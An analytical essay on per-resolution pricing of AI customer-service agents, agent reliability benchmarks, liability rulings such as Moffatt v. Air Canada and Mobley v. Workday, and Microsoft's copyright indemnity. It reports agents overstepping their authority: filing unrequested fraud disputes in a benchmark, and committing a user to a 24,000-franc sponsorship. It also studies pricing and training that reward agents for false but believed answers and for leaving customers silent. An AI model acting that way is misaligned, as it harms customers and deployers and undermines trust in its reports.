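Customer service is the largest market for outcome pricing. Vendors earn their fee when a conversation is resolved, and often the only evidence of that is that the customer stopped writing. Three vendors publish enough about their pricing to compare. Intercom sells an agent called Fin, Zendesk sells agents alongside its help-desk software, and Sierra, a start-up founded by the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, builds agents to order. In the examples below, the vendor is the provider and the deployer is a shop.

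### What counts as resolved

According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, each outcome costs $0.99, on top of a $49 monthly plan that includes the first 50. Most outcomes are resolutions, which can be confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "That helped", and assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help and stays silent for 24 hours. Intercom charges once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

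Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, or when its AI agent, Fin, detects frustration and hands the case over. But if a customer is frustrated by Fin's answer and leaves without saying so, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and the shop pays $0.99. Intercom discloses this rule and suggests that shops set escalation rules to make such cases rarer. Still, it earns more from frustrated customers when Fin fails to detect their frustration.

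The shop also pays if an employee steps in before the customer has asked for a person. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest (2025) described how this affected a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When a camera station fails, a queue forms and the operator needs help quickly. Fin often replied with completely wrong steps, so the company's staff stepped in, and Intercom billed the company for a resolution. To avoid the fee, staff had to wait while the operator tried every useless step and then asked for a person.

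According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop shops from avoiding payment by interrupting good answers. That worry is reasonable, since a shop could otherwise have staff send a quick message after each correct answer. Another forum user suggested allowing such corrections and investigating accounts that make too many. In May 2025 an Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in was good judgment and passed the complaint on, but the rule remains in Intercom's pricing.

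Zendesk waits longer before counting a conversation as resolved, and adds a check. Since May 18, 2026, it has sorted the conversations its AI agents handle into three tiers. If an employee has to finish the job, Zendesk records an assisted escalation. If the customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours, Zendesk uses a large language model to assess from the transcript whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. A conversation that passes is a verified resolution, and one that fails is a contained resolution. Only verified resolutions use up the client's paid allowance. BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model* puts their starting price at about $1.50 each. Chris Donato, Zendesk's president, told CIO Dive that if the AI handles 90% of a problem and a person does the rest, Zendesk doesn't count it.

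Sierra negotiates with each buyer which outcomes it will be paid for. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives the examples of a resolved support conversation, a saved cancellation and an upsell. Taylor has said that a transfer to a real person is free, in an interview quoted in Morgan's *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* Sierra's own page says only that there is no charge for unresolved or escalated cases "in most cases". Some of the negotiated outcomes carry more risk than an answered question. For example, an agent paid for each saved cancellation could earn the fee by offering a discount that the shop never authorised.

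Not charging for cases transferred to an employee protects the shop from paying for failed work, but it gives the vendor a reason to prefer an answer to a transfer. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right about a refund, a wrong answer would cost the shop $300, and an employee could settle the question for $6. Answering would cost the shop an average of $120, so the agent should transfer the case. But the vendor earns its fee if the agent answers and the customer believes the answer, and earns nothing if the agent transfers the case.

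Intercom has partly removed this problem by charging $0.99 for what it calls a procedure handoff, in which Fin follows the shop's instructions for a task and then passes the case to a person or another system. Intercom therefore loses nothing when Fin hands over a case that the shop planned for a person to finish. Handovers under the shop's general escalation rules are still free, so the problem remains for cases that nobody planned for.

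### A false refund rule

Suppose a shop accepts returns of sale items for 14 days. A customer who has just bought a $300 coat on sale asks the agent how long she has to return it. The agent confidently tells her 60 days. She writes "Great, thanks" and leaves the chat. On day 45 she sends the coat back, and the shop's staff can find no 60-day rule.

Intercom would count a confirmed resolution and charge $0.99. The conversation has a clear question, a direct answer and a satisfied customer. Zendesk says its model evaluates the conversation's text, so the conversation would probably pass unless the model also compares the answer with the shop's actual policy. Sierra would charge the fee its contract sets for a resolved case.

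| What happens | Fin | Zendesk | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer thanks the agent for a false answer | Fee | Fee if the model judges the request resolved | Fee if the contract counts it as resolved |
| Frustrated customer leaves silently | Fee | Fee if the model judges the request resolved | Depends on the contract |
| Employee corrects the agent before the customer asks for help | Fee | No fee | Depends on the contract |
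| Agent transfers a case it cannot finish | No fee, except for a procedure handoff | No fee | No fee in most cases |

If the customer reopens the original conversation on day 45, Intercom takes its $0.99 charge off the bill, but the charge stands if she phones or starts a new chat instead. Fin might then correctly tell her that she is too late, and if she gives up, the shop pays a second $0.99.

The shop bears the larger loss if it honours the false rule, and the customer bears it if the shop refuses, unless she takes legal action, as a passenger successfully did over a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. The vendor loses at most its fee, unless other clauses in its contract make it liable for more.

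The opposite mistake is harder to discover. If the shop allows 60 days and the agent says 14, the customer may keep a coat she could have returned. She bears the whole loss, and the shop keeps the sale. She doesn't know anything went wrong, and the shop has little reason to look for the mistake. Intercom would treat her silence as an assumed resolution.

How soon an error becomes apparent therefore matters a great deal. If an agent gives the wrong steps for a password reset, the customer finds out within minutes and comes back, so the vendor earns nothing. A false refund rule may take weeks to cause trouble, and a false statement about what a warranty covers may take years. Waiting 72 hours instead of 24 catches few of these slower errors. Intercom's reversal rule has no stated time limit, which is an advantage, but it works only if the customer returns to the same conversation.

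### What the Fin guarantee covers

Intercom offers two guarantees. The first refunds fees but does not cover such losses. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* offers dissatisfied new customers up to $1 million back within 90 days. The legal terms in Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) limit the refund to fees for Fin's resolutions in that period and require the customer to have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. A shop that barely qualifies would get back about $250, and a shop would need more than a million resolutions in 90 days to reach the $1 million ceiling.

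This protection is useful to a company that wants to try Fin without much risk, but it doesn't cover losses from Fin's mistakes. A shop that paid $5,000 in fees and lost $50,000 to false refund promises could use it to recover only the $5,000.

The second guarantee puts more of Intercom's money at risk. Intercom promises to pay $1 million to a customer in its Success Program if Fin's resolution rate doesn't reach 65%, the rate Intercom says its studies found for human staff. The programme is for businesses in North America or Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. At that volume, a 65% rate would bring Intercom about $161,000 a month in fees, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees.

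This guarantee insures volume. A large business wants to know that Fin will take enough conversations away from its staff, and $1 million is a serious promise that it will. But Intercom defines the resolution rate as the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, including assumed resolutions. An agent therefore raises the rate by giving the false refund rule, and would lower it by transferring the question because it wasn't sure.

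The fixed payment strengthens Intercom's incentive not to make Fin more cautious if its resolution rate is only just above the 65% threshold. For a business with 250,000 conversations a month, falling from 65% to 64% means 2,500 fewer resolutions a month and could cost Intercom $1 million. Most customers are probably well above the threshold, since Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* gives an average rate of 76%. Neither guarantee covers a false answer or a refund the agent had no authority to grant.

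### Testing whether an agent follows the rules

Vendors can test for such failures before launch. One of the best-known tests is Sierra's *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gives agents a company's policy document and tools for reading and changing its records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see about what the customer wants. In one task, a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

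At the end of each conversation, a program compares the company's database with the single correct result. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The original benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Yao and colleagues also measured whether agents succeed every time. Their pass^k score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, they estimate its score on that task as

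> C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed eight times running only 43% of the time, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43, if the attempts are independent. For a shop whose customers ask the same question thousands of times, this says more than a single average.

A much steadier agent can have the same 90% average. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 score is also 90%. This agent is easier to fix because one trial of each task reveals the problem, whereas the erratic agent may well pass that trial and then fail a real customer.

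In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same retail task eight times in a row was under 25%. That is poor, but the chance would have been only about 2% if every retail task had been equally hard for it.

Yao and colleagues then repeated the test without the policy document. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes seem to have come from common sense rather than from following the shop's rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules were less intuitive, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A good score that an agent could have earned without reading any rules is weak evidence that it would follow a shop's unusual refund rule.

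An agent can also pass while breaking policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database in the correct state. Similarly, if the agent changed no records and gave the required facts, also stating the false refund rule wouldn't affect its score.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights against policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail. On the 26 remaining tasks, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a best accuracy of 83.1%.

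The study behind these scores, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), ran each task five times. The most accurate agent scored 0.77 for outcome consistency. Another agent was nearly as accurate, at 78.5%, but its consistency score was only 0.50. A buyer who compared only accuracy would see little difference between them.

The 2024 results are now mostly outdated. A 2025 successor has the agent guide a customer through technical support for a phone service, and by November 2026 the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* was 99.1%. Agents still often fail harder tests. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, released in March 2026, tests banking support with 698 policy and product documents, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and 9.3% four times in a row. GPT-5.5 later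 scored 37.4% and 20.6%.

By December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same banking tasks. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its main index in September, so the ranking may omit some of the newest models.

In the banking test, Sierra found that many models carried out the correct actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. A customer who got the new card would probably leave satisfied, and a vendor charging per resolution would collect its fee. But the agent fails the benchmark because the extra dispute changes the database.

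Much also depends on how well the agent is built. In September 2026 Sierra released a test in which an AI developer builds a customer-service agent from a simulated company's records and can question the client. According to Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, agents built by Claude Opus 5 working alone passed 23.9% of the final tests, compared with 82.2% when a model of the same class worked with an experienced engineer. The AI developers asked at most four questions on tasks where only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, and an agent can't follow a refund rule that its developer never learned about. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the same test, adds that the AI developers shipped the first design that ran.

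### What the price rewards

There is a fairly strong case that per-resolution pricing encourages vendors to test for ordinary failures. A vendor paid per conversation earns the same whether or not its agent helps, but one paid $0.99 per resolution has a financial reason to find out where its agent fails. Intercom reports that the average resolution rate of its agent, Fin, has risen from 30% at launch to 76%. For a business with 100,000 conversations a month, that raises Intercom's monthly fees from about $30,000 to $75,000. General AI models also improved enormously over the same period, so pricing can't explain all of the rise in Fin's resolution rate.

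The vendors also test for qualities they don't bill for, which suggests that they care about more than the next fee. Intercom says that its Apex 2.0 model produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). Fin has components that check its answers and its compliance with policy, according to an Amazon Web Services case study. Sierra published a benchmark on which even the best models do badly.

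But the fee explains little of this extra testing, because a vendor earns as much from a false answer that the customer believes as from a true one. Reputation and the demands of large buyers are more likely reasons. Suppose Fin gives a shop's customers 500 false refund answers a month, and they believe all of them. Halving that number would earn Intercom no extra fees. If the improvement also made Fin cautious enough to transfer another 1,000 doubtful cases to staff, Intercom would lose $990 a month. This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

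The problem may also affect training. Intercom trained its own model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward behavior that earns a reward, and VentureBeat reports that the training used real resolution outcomes. This should make Fin better at solving problems, but if assumed resolutions count as successes, it also rewards whatever makes customers stop writing. Confirmed resolutions are a better signal but not a fully reliable one, since the customer with the coat confirmed hers.

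Zendesk's arrangement is better in one important respect, because a customer's silence alone doesn't earn the fee. If the conversation shows that the agent never dealt with the request, Zendesk's checking model can mark it unresolved. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* argues that charging for verified resolutions aligns the vendor's business model with its customers' results. That is plausible for failures visible in the text, but Zendesk runs the checker and earns more when the checker is lenient. A checker that also read the shop's policies and order records could catch the false refund rule, but Zendesk would lose a fee each time it did.

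### Vendors grade their own results

Buyers have little reliable information for comparing these agents, and nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the vendors' resolution rates. *AI Support Agent Resolution Rates* (Timms, 2026) found that vendors advertise rates of 65% to 86%, while evidence from actual use mostly shows 40% to 70%. The rates in Fin's own published case studies were 42% to 50%. Timms attributes most of the gap to differing definitions of "resolved". Timms co-founded a rival software company and so has an interest in the comparison, but the definitions do differ in the vendors' own rules.

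Intercom cites independent tests in which Fin beat its competitors on resolution rate, but Fin's customers ran them. A company that ran the same test and preferred a competitor would probably not be a Fin customer, so these results are bound to look favorable.

A reported resolution rate can also change without any change in the agent. Until May 2026, Zendesk's rate counted only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained resolutions too, although customers still don't pay for them. Contained resolutions are conversations that Zendesk's own checker did not verify. If a shop had 1,000 conversations, of which 400 were verified and 200 contained, its rate would have risen from 40% to 60% under the new definition. Zendesk told customers to expect an increase.

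A shop can measure how often the agent gives false answers fairly easily itself. It could pick 300 conversations at random and have an employee compare the agent's statements with the shop's policies. If the employee finds no false statements, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its conversations contain one. At five minutes per conversation, the check takes 25 hours. The sample has to include conversations that ended with a satisfied customer, because nobody would otherwise reread them.

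Some deployers already do part of this work. In the forum discussion that bosbeest started, another Fin user described auditing hundreds of poor replies to find the topics on which Fin repeatedly failed, then rewriting the company's help articles. That audit started from replies already known to be poor, so it would miss the false refund rule. The company paid its own staff for the checking, and if their corrections raise Fin's resolution rate, the company will also pay Intercom more.

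## Air Canada and Workday: who answers for an AI's decisions

A customer who relies on an AI agent's false answer is not a party to the contract between the business and its AI vendor, so other law determines whether she gets her money back. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, pay for what it told a passenger. A federal court in California has let job applicants sue Workday, the vendor whose software employers used, but has not yet decided whether Workday did anything wrong.

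### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

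Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. Moffatt later sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the issue so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund, so Moffatt brought a small claim.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The phrase is his, though it is often quoted as Air Canada's. He held that the chatbot was part of the company's website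 and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required proof that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. He also found the reliance reasonable, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

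Negligence is the part of the decision that matters most for testing, because it required the airline to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. In principle, a company that tested its chatbot well could still make a false statement and owe nothing. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline did not tell him what kind of chatbot it used, so he never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. The decision therefore gives companies little guidance on what to do before launch.

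The Air Canada ruling might even encourage companies to rely on disclaimers instead of checking their chatbots' answers. The airline also claimed that its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, protected it. Rivers rejected this defence because the airline had not submitted the relevant terms, which leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have worked. Writing a disclaimer and submitting it as evidence costs much less than checking a chatbot's answers against every company policy.

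Fifteen months after Moffatt's first flight, Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. If one misled customer in 50 kept a screenshot and pursued an $800 claim for that long, each false answer would cost the airline an average of $16. This error came to light only because Moffatt asked for the promised money. If the chatbot had denied that a discount existed, the error would probably have stayed hidden, as with the sale coat.

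### Blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, has since barred roughly the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the law as stopping them from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford paper on tort law, describes it more narrowly, as stopping defendants from using the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

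The narrower description is more useful because it shows what defendants can still argue. A deployer can say that it took reasonable care or that the vendor was at fault. The vendor can answer that the deployer gave the agent bad instructions. As Yao points out, AB 316 leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a similar Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

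Dividing responsibility will often be difficult. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to a payment that size.

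Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from its authority. Courts would then judge the agent's developer against a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which covers whether the agent checks its constraints, discloses uncertainty, confirms its steps and keeps records fit for an investigation. Developers could test for most of these behaviors before launch. The standard is only a proposal, but it offers the kind of guidance that *Moffatt* lacks.

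*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. It too rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, as well as the defence that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities, much as Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

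Google has far more at stake. Schneier estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds, and he would welcome Google having to make such errors extremely rare.

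Schneier also argues that if a company were liable for its human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for AI doing the same work, it would have a reason to replace them even where the AI made more mistakes. Holding the deployer liable removes that incentive. But the deployer may be unable to fix the agent, and the vendor that could fix it may owe very little.

### What the deployer can recover

Suppose a vendor's AI agent makes a false promise to 1,000 of a deployer's customers, and the deployer pays each of them $800, or $800,000 in all. The deployer then seeks recourse, which means trying to recover the money from the vendor. It pays the vendor $5,000 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, or $60,000. Even if the deployer proves that the vendor broke the contract, it still bears $740,000 of the loss. Under the "as is" terms common for AI software,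 it would probably bear the whole loss.

The cap greatly weakens the vendor's incentive to test. A testing programme that halved the errors would save $400,000, but the deployer would get all of it because the vendor would still owe $60,000. The vendor would save nothing until fewer than 75 customers were misled.

| Situation | Deployer loses | Vendor loses | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 customers claim | $740,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |
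| Testing halves the errors, and all 500 claim | $340,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| 1,000 errors, but only 5% of customers claim | Nothing | $40,000 | $760,000 |
| Testing halves the errors, and 5% claim | Nothing | $20,000 | $380,000 |

If the programme costs $50,000 and every customer claims, the deployer should be willing to pay for it. It could run the tests itself, pay the vendor to run them or demand a higher cap. But if only one customer in 20 claims, the whole loss falls under the cap and the deployer can pass it all on to the vendor. Testing would then save the vendor only $20,000, so neither company would pay for the programme, even though it prevents $400,000 of harm.

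If customers notice errors and bring claims, a ruling like *Moffatt* therefore gives deployers a reason to test the AI. It gives vendors much less reason, unless deployers respond to their own liability by bargaining for better terms. If the customers could sue the vendor directly, the cap wouldn't apply to them, since they never agreed to it. All 1,000 claims would then cost the vendor $800,000, and halving the errors would save it $400,000. The applicants in the California case are asking for this kind of direct liability.

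### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, but the statutes define "employer" to include any "agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that when an employer hands part of its screening to Workday, Workday becomes its agent and is itself liable if the screening discriminates. His surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

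Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) records, the claim that Workday was an employment agency. But she allowed the agent claims to proceed, because Workday's software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker has only supplied a tool.

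The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the alleged facts were true and asked whether they would support a claim. Most of the later rulings in the plaintiffs' favor are also preliminary.

| Date | Ruling | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Agent claims proceed | The theory is legally possible if the allegations are true |
| May 2025 | Preliminary approval of a nationwide group for age claims | Applicants may receive notice and join, and Workday may challenge the group later |
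| June 2026 | California claims proceed | An agent can be directly liable for its own conduct under state law, again if the allegations are true |
| July 2026 | No early appeal | Workday must wait to challenge the age claims in a higher court |

The June 2026 ruling matters because Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under California law, an agent is liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so Workday could not avoid liability just because the law did not cover a particular employer.

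The age claims could still fail if the courts accept Workday's argument that the federal age statute doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin has let the claims continue, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she concluded a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the wider theory against a more basic objection: an agent normally works under its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that an employer needs only the right to control, which it keeps because it can switch features off, overrule the software or end the contract. Chang would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much weight its software's output carries. A vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never overrule would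 be an agent, but one that supplies an unscored list of candidates would not.

This is a sensible test, but it suggests that vendors could easily avoid liability by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters merely approve what the software suggests, but somebody would then have to prove how recruiters at each employer behaved. In January 2026, plaintiffs sued Eightfold, whose software only recommends candidates, under credit-reporting law instead of the agent theory.

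Contracts can also make another party pay after a court has decided who is liable. Chang considers this an advantage and points out that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. But if an employer promises to reimburse Workday for discrimination claims, it again has more financial reason than Workday to test the software, even though it can't see the scoring rules.

### Where the Workday case stands

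In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, customers configure the features themselves, and there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

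Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim that a quick rejection shows the AI at work. But it is little evidence of whether the features put older applicants at a disadvantage, because few applications lead to an offer anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, reported in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications.

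An applicant therefore can't tell from a rejection, or even from 100 of them, that anything went wrong. To find out, somebody has to compare how different groups fared across thousands of applications, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get the data. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records and so didn't have to produce them. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

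Government agencies are less likely to do the comparison for them. Chang describes an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring.

### Bias tests protected by privilege

Workday tests its products for bias. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, but Beeler denied the request in the same May 2026 order, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Favro, in *AI Governance*, explains that Workday tests its three disputed features under the direction of its lawyers, and that only people who need the data, code and results for legal advice may see them. Beeler accepted that the lawyers had selected the data and that handing it over could therefore reveal their thinking.

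A good argument for this protection is that a vendor may prefer not to test its model if it expects to hand every bad result to its opponents, and an untested model is worse for applicants than one tested in secret. But the protection is conditional. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler relied on three facts: lawyers curated the data, the purpose was legal advice and not business use, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. A vendor risks losing the privilege if it shares its results widely with its product teams, or with the employers deciding whether to trust the software.

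The plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentions its bias testing, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday can therefore still advertise its testing, and employers who read the fact sheet learn that the tests took place but not how the software performed.

California's employment regulations of October 2025 have the opposite effect. They define agents in much the same terms as Lin's ruling, and they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This gives vendors a direct incentive to test well. But a vendor that relies on good results in court would probably have to disclose them, so it may be tempted to test privately first and commission a test for publication only once it expects to pass.

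### Whether the rulings changed testing

There is little evidence that these cases have led to better testing. A year before the tribunal ruled, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but it was responding to a complaint about a single answer. Workday has tested its software while facing a large lawsuit, but that doesn't establish that the lawsuit is the reason.

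The clearest response has come from lawyers. Maatman and colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris advise companies to place bias testing under legal counsel, which changes who sees a test but may not improve it. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they also urge employers to find out whether anyone regularly audits the outcomes of their hiring software, and to review their audit rights, warranties and indemnities. If many employers obtained those rights, vendors would have a commercial reason to test. But the advice doesn't show how many employers have asked for such rights or obtained them.

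New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year and to publish the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

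Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these audits at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

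Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that good, but an employer with a bad result can also avoid publishing it by deciding that its recruiters exercise enough judgment to put the tool outside the law. The agent theory in *Mobley* leaves vendors a similar way to avoid liability.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, so a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500, probably much more than an audit. But if the city caught only one such employer in 1,000, the expected penalty would be about $550. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The audits required of employers need to test only for race and sex, so an employer's software could pass every one while rejecting older applicants at the rates the *Mobley* plaintiffs allege.

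## Microsoft's copyright indemnity and its testing conditions

A contract can also lead companies to test their products if it promises money only to those that did. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft indemnifies customers who build products on its AI models. If a third party sues a customer for copyright infringement over the product's output, Microsoft will defend the case and pay any adverse judgment, provided the customer tested the product for copied material and kept a report.

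### How the promise grew

Microsoft made the original offer on September 7, 2023, in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* (Smith and Nowbar, 2023). The offer took effect on October 1 and covered the commercial versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to Microsoft (2023), it excluded free and consumer products and any Copilot that a customer had built itself.

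On November 15 Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, which companies use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. ciplawyer.cn's *Microsoft’s Shield for AI Users Against Copyright Claims* (2023) notes that OpenAI had already announced something very similar.

The extension made the risk harder for Microsoft to control. Microsoft sets the instructions and filters in an ordinary Copilot, but a company that builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI can change both, so Microsoft could have to pay for the results of that company's choices. The testing requirement took effect on December 1, about two weeks after the extension.

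Microsoft's product terms set five conditions. The customer must not disable or evade the safety systems, and must not use output that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe. It must have rights to its inputs, including data used to customise the model. The claim can't be about trademarks. If the product's instructions or safety systems are adjustable, the customer must also have adopted every safeguard on a separate list.

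Microsoft's volume licences can require customers to defend Microsoft against third parties' intellectual-property claims. The commitment lifts that duty only if the customer meets all five conditions, so a customer that fails one might have to pay for Microsoft's defence as well as its own.

### The required safeguards

For products built on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets these requirements:

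| Type of product | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| All | Include a system instruction, which is standing text sent to the model with each request, telling it not to infringe copyright |
| All | Test the product for reproduced third-party content, deal with any significant continuing reproduction, and keep a report to give Microsoft if a claim arises |
| Open-ended writing, such as journalism | Block known protected text, and block jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards) |
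| Open-ended code generation | Block known protected code, or label it and comply with any licence the label cites; also block jailbreaks |
| Images, speech transcription and other uses | Nothing further |

The only requirement for GitHub's coding products is that the customer either block code that the duplicate filter recognises or comply with the licences the filter cites.

The testing requirement is loose. Microsoft accepts red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures), systematic measurement or an equivalent method. It sets no minimum number of prompts or pass mark and doesn't require an outside tester. Customers have to test their own product but not Microsoft's underlying services.

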